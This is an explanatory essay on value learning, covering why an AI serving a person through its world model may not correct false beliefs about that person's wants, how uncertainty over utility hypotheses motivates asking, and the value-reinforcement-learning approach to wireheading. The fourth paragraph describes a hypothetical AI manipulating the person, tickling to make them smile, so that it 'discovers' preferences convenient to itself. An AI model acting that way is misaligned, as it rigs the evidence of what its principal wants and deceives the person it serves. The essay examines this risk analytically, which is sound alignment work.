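Lao Mein, a commenter on LessWrong, raised another objection to Cannell's design. If A's objective is to serve B as A's current model portrays B, then A has no evident reason to improve the model. Suppose A believes that B loves chess, but B has only been humouring A. Finding this out would lead to a future with too little chess by A's present standards.

Cannell has argued more generally that a good utility function refers to the world model and so benefits whenever the model improves. A's curiosity and its need to predict B should also correct many errors, including the one about chess if B keeps making excuses. But neither gives A much reason to go out of its way to ask, and mistakes that never cause a wrong prediction will last longest.

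An objective defined over uncertain wants would change this. A would keep several hypotheses $u$ about what B wants, each with a probability $C(u)$, and value an action $a$ by the average:

$$V(a) = \sum_u C(u)\,u(a).$$

Suppose A gives a 60% chance that B wants to win and a 40% chance that B wants a close game. A can lose on purpose, which satisfies the first want, or play properly, which satisfies the second. If satisfying B's actual want is worth 1, losing on purpose has an expected value of 0.6. Asking B first is awkward, which subtracts 0.1, but it lets A choose correctly, so its expected value is 0.9. If A instead treated its best guess as certain, it would value losing on purpose at 1 and asking at 0.9, so it would never ask.

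*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) builds an agent on this principle. It treats reward as evidence about the true utility function and not as the thing to maximise. After receiving reward $r$ in state $s$, it rules out every hypothesis that would have given a different reward there:

$$C(u \mid s, r) \propto C(u)\,[\,u(s)=r\,],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the equation holds and 0 otherwise. The paper separates the true reward from the one the agent observes, which may be corrupt, and the update has to rely on the second.

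This still lets A cheat. If A takes every smile as proof that B enjoys the present game, and knows it can make B smile by tickling, it can plan to "discover" that B loves whichever game A finds easiest. Consistent reasoning rules this out because A's later beliefs, averaged over everything it expects to observe, must equal its present ones. A therefore can't expect to be persuaded in a particular direction. To reason this way, A has to discount smiles it produced by tickling, which requires understanding how its own actions affect the evidence.

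B may also not have settled wants for A to discover. *Embedded Agency* compares the task to helping a toddler, who can seem to want almost anything, depending on how you set up the questions. The hypotheses in $C(u)$, such as "B wants to win," must be stated in the terms of A's world model. So uncertainty gives A a reason to keep checking its connection to B's wants, but it doesn't supply the concepts that the connection needs.
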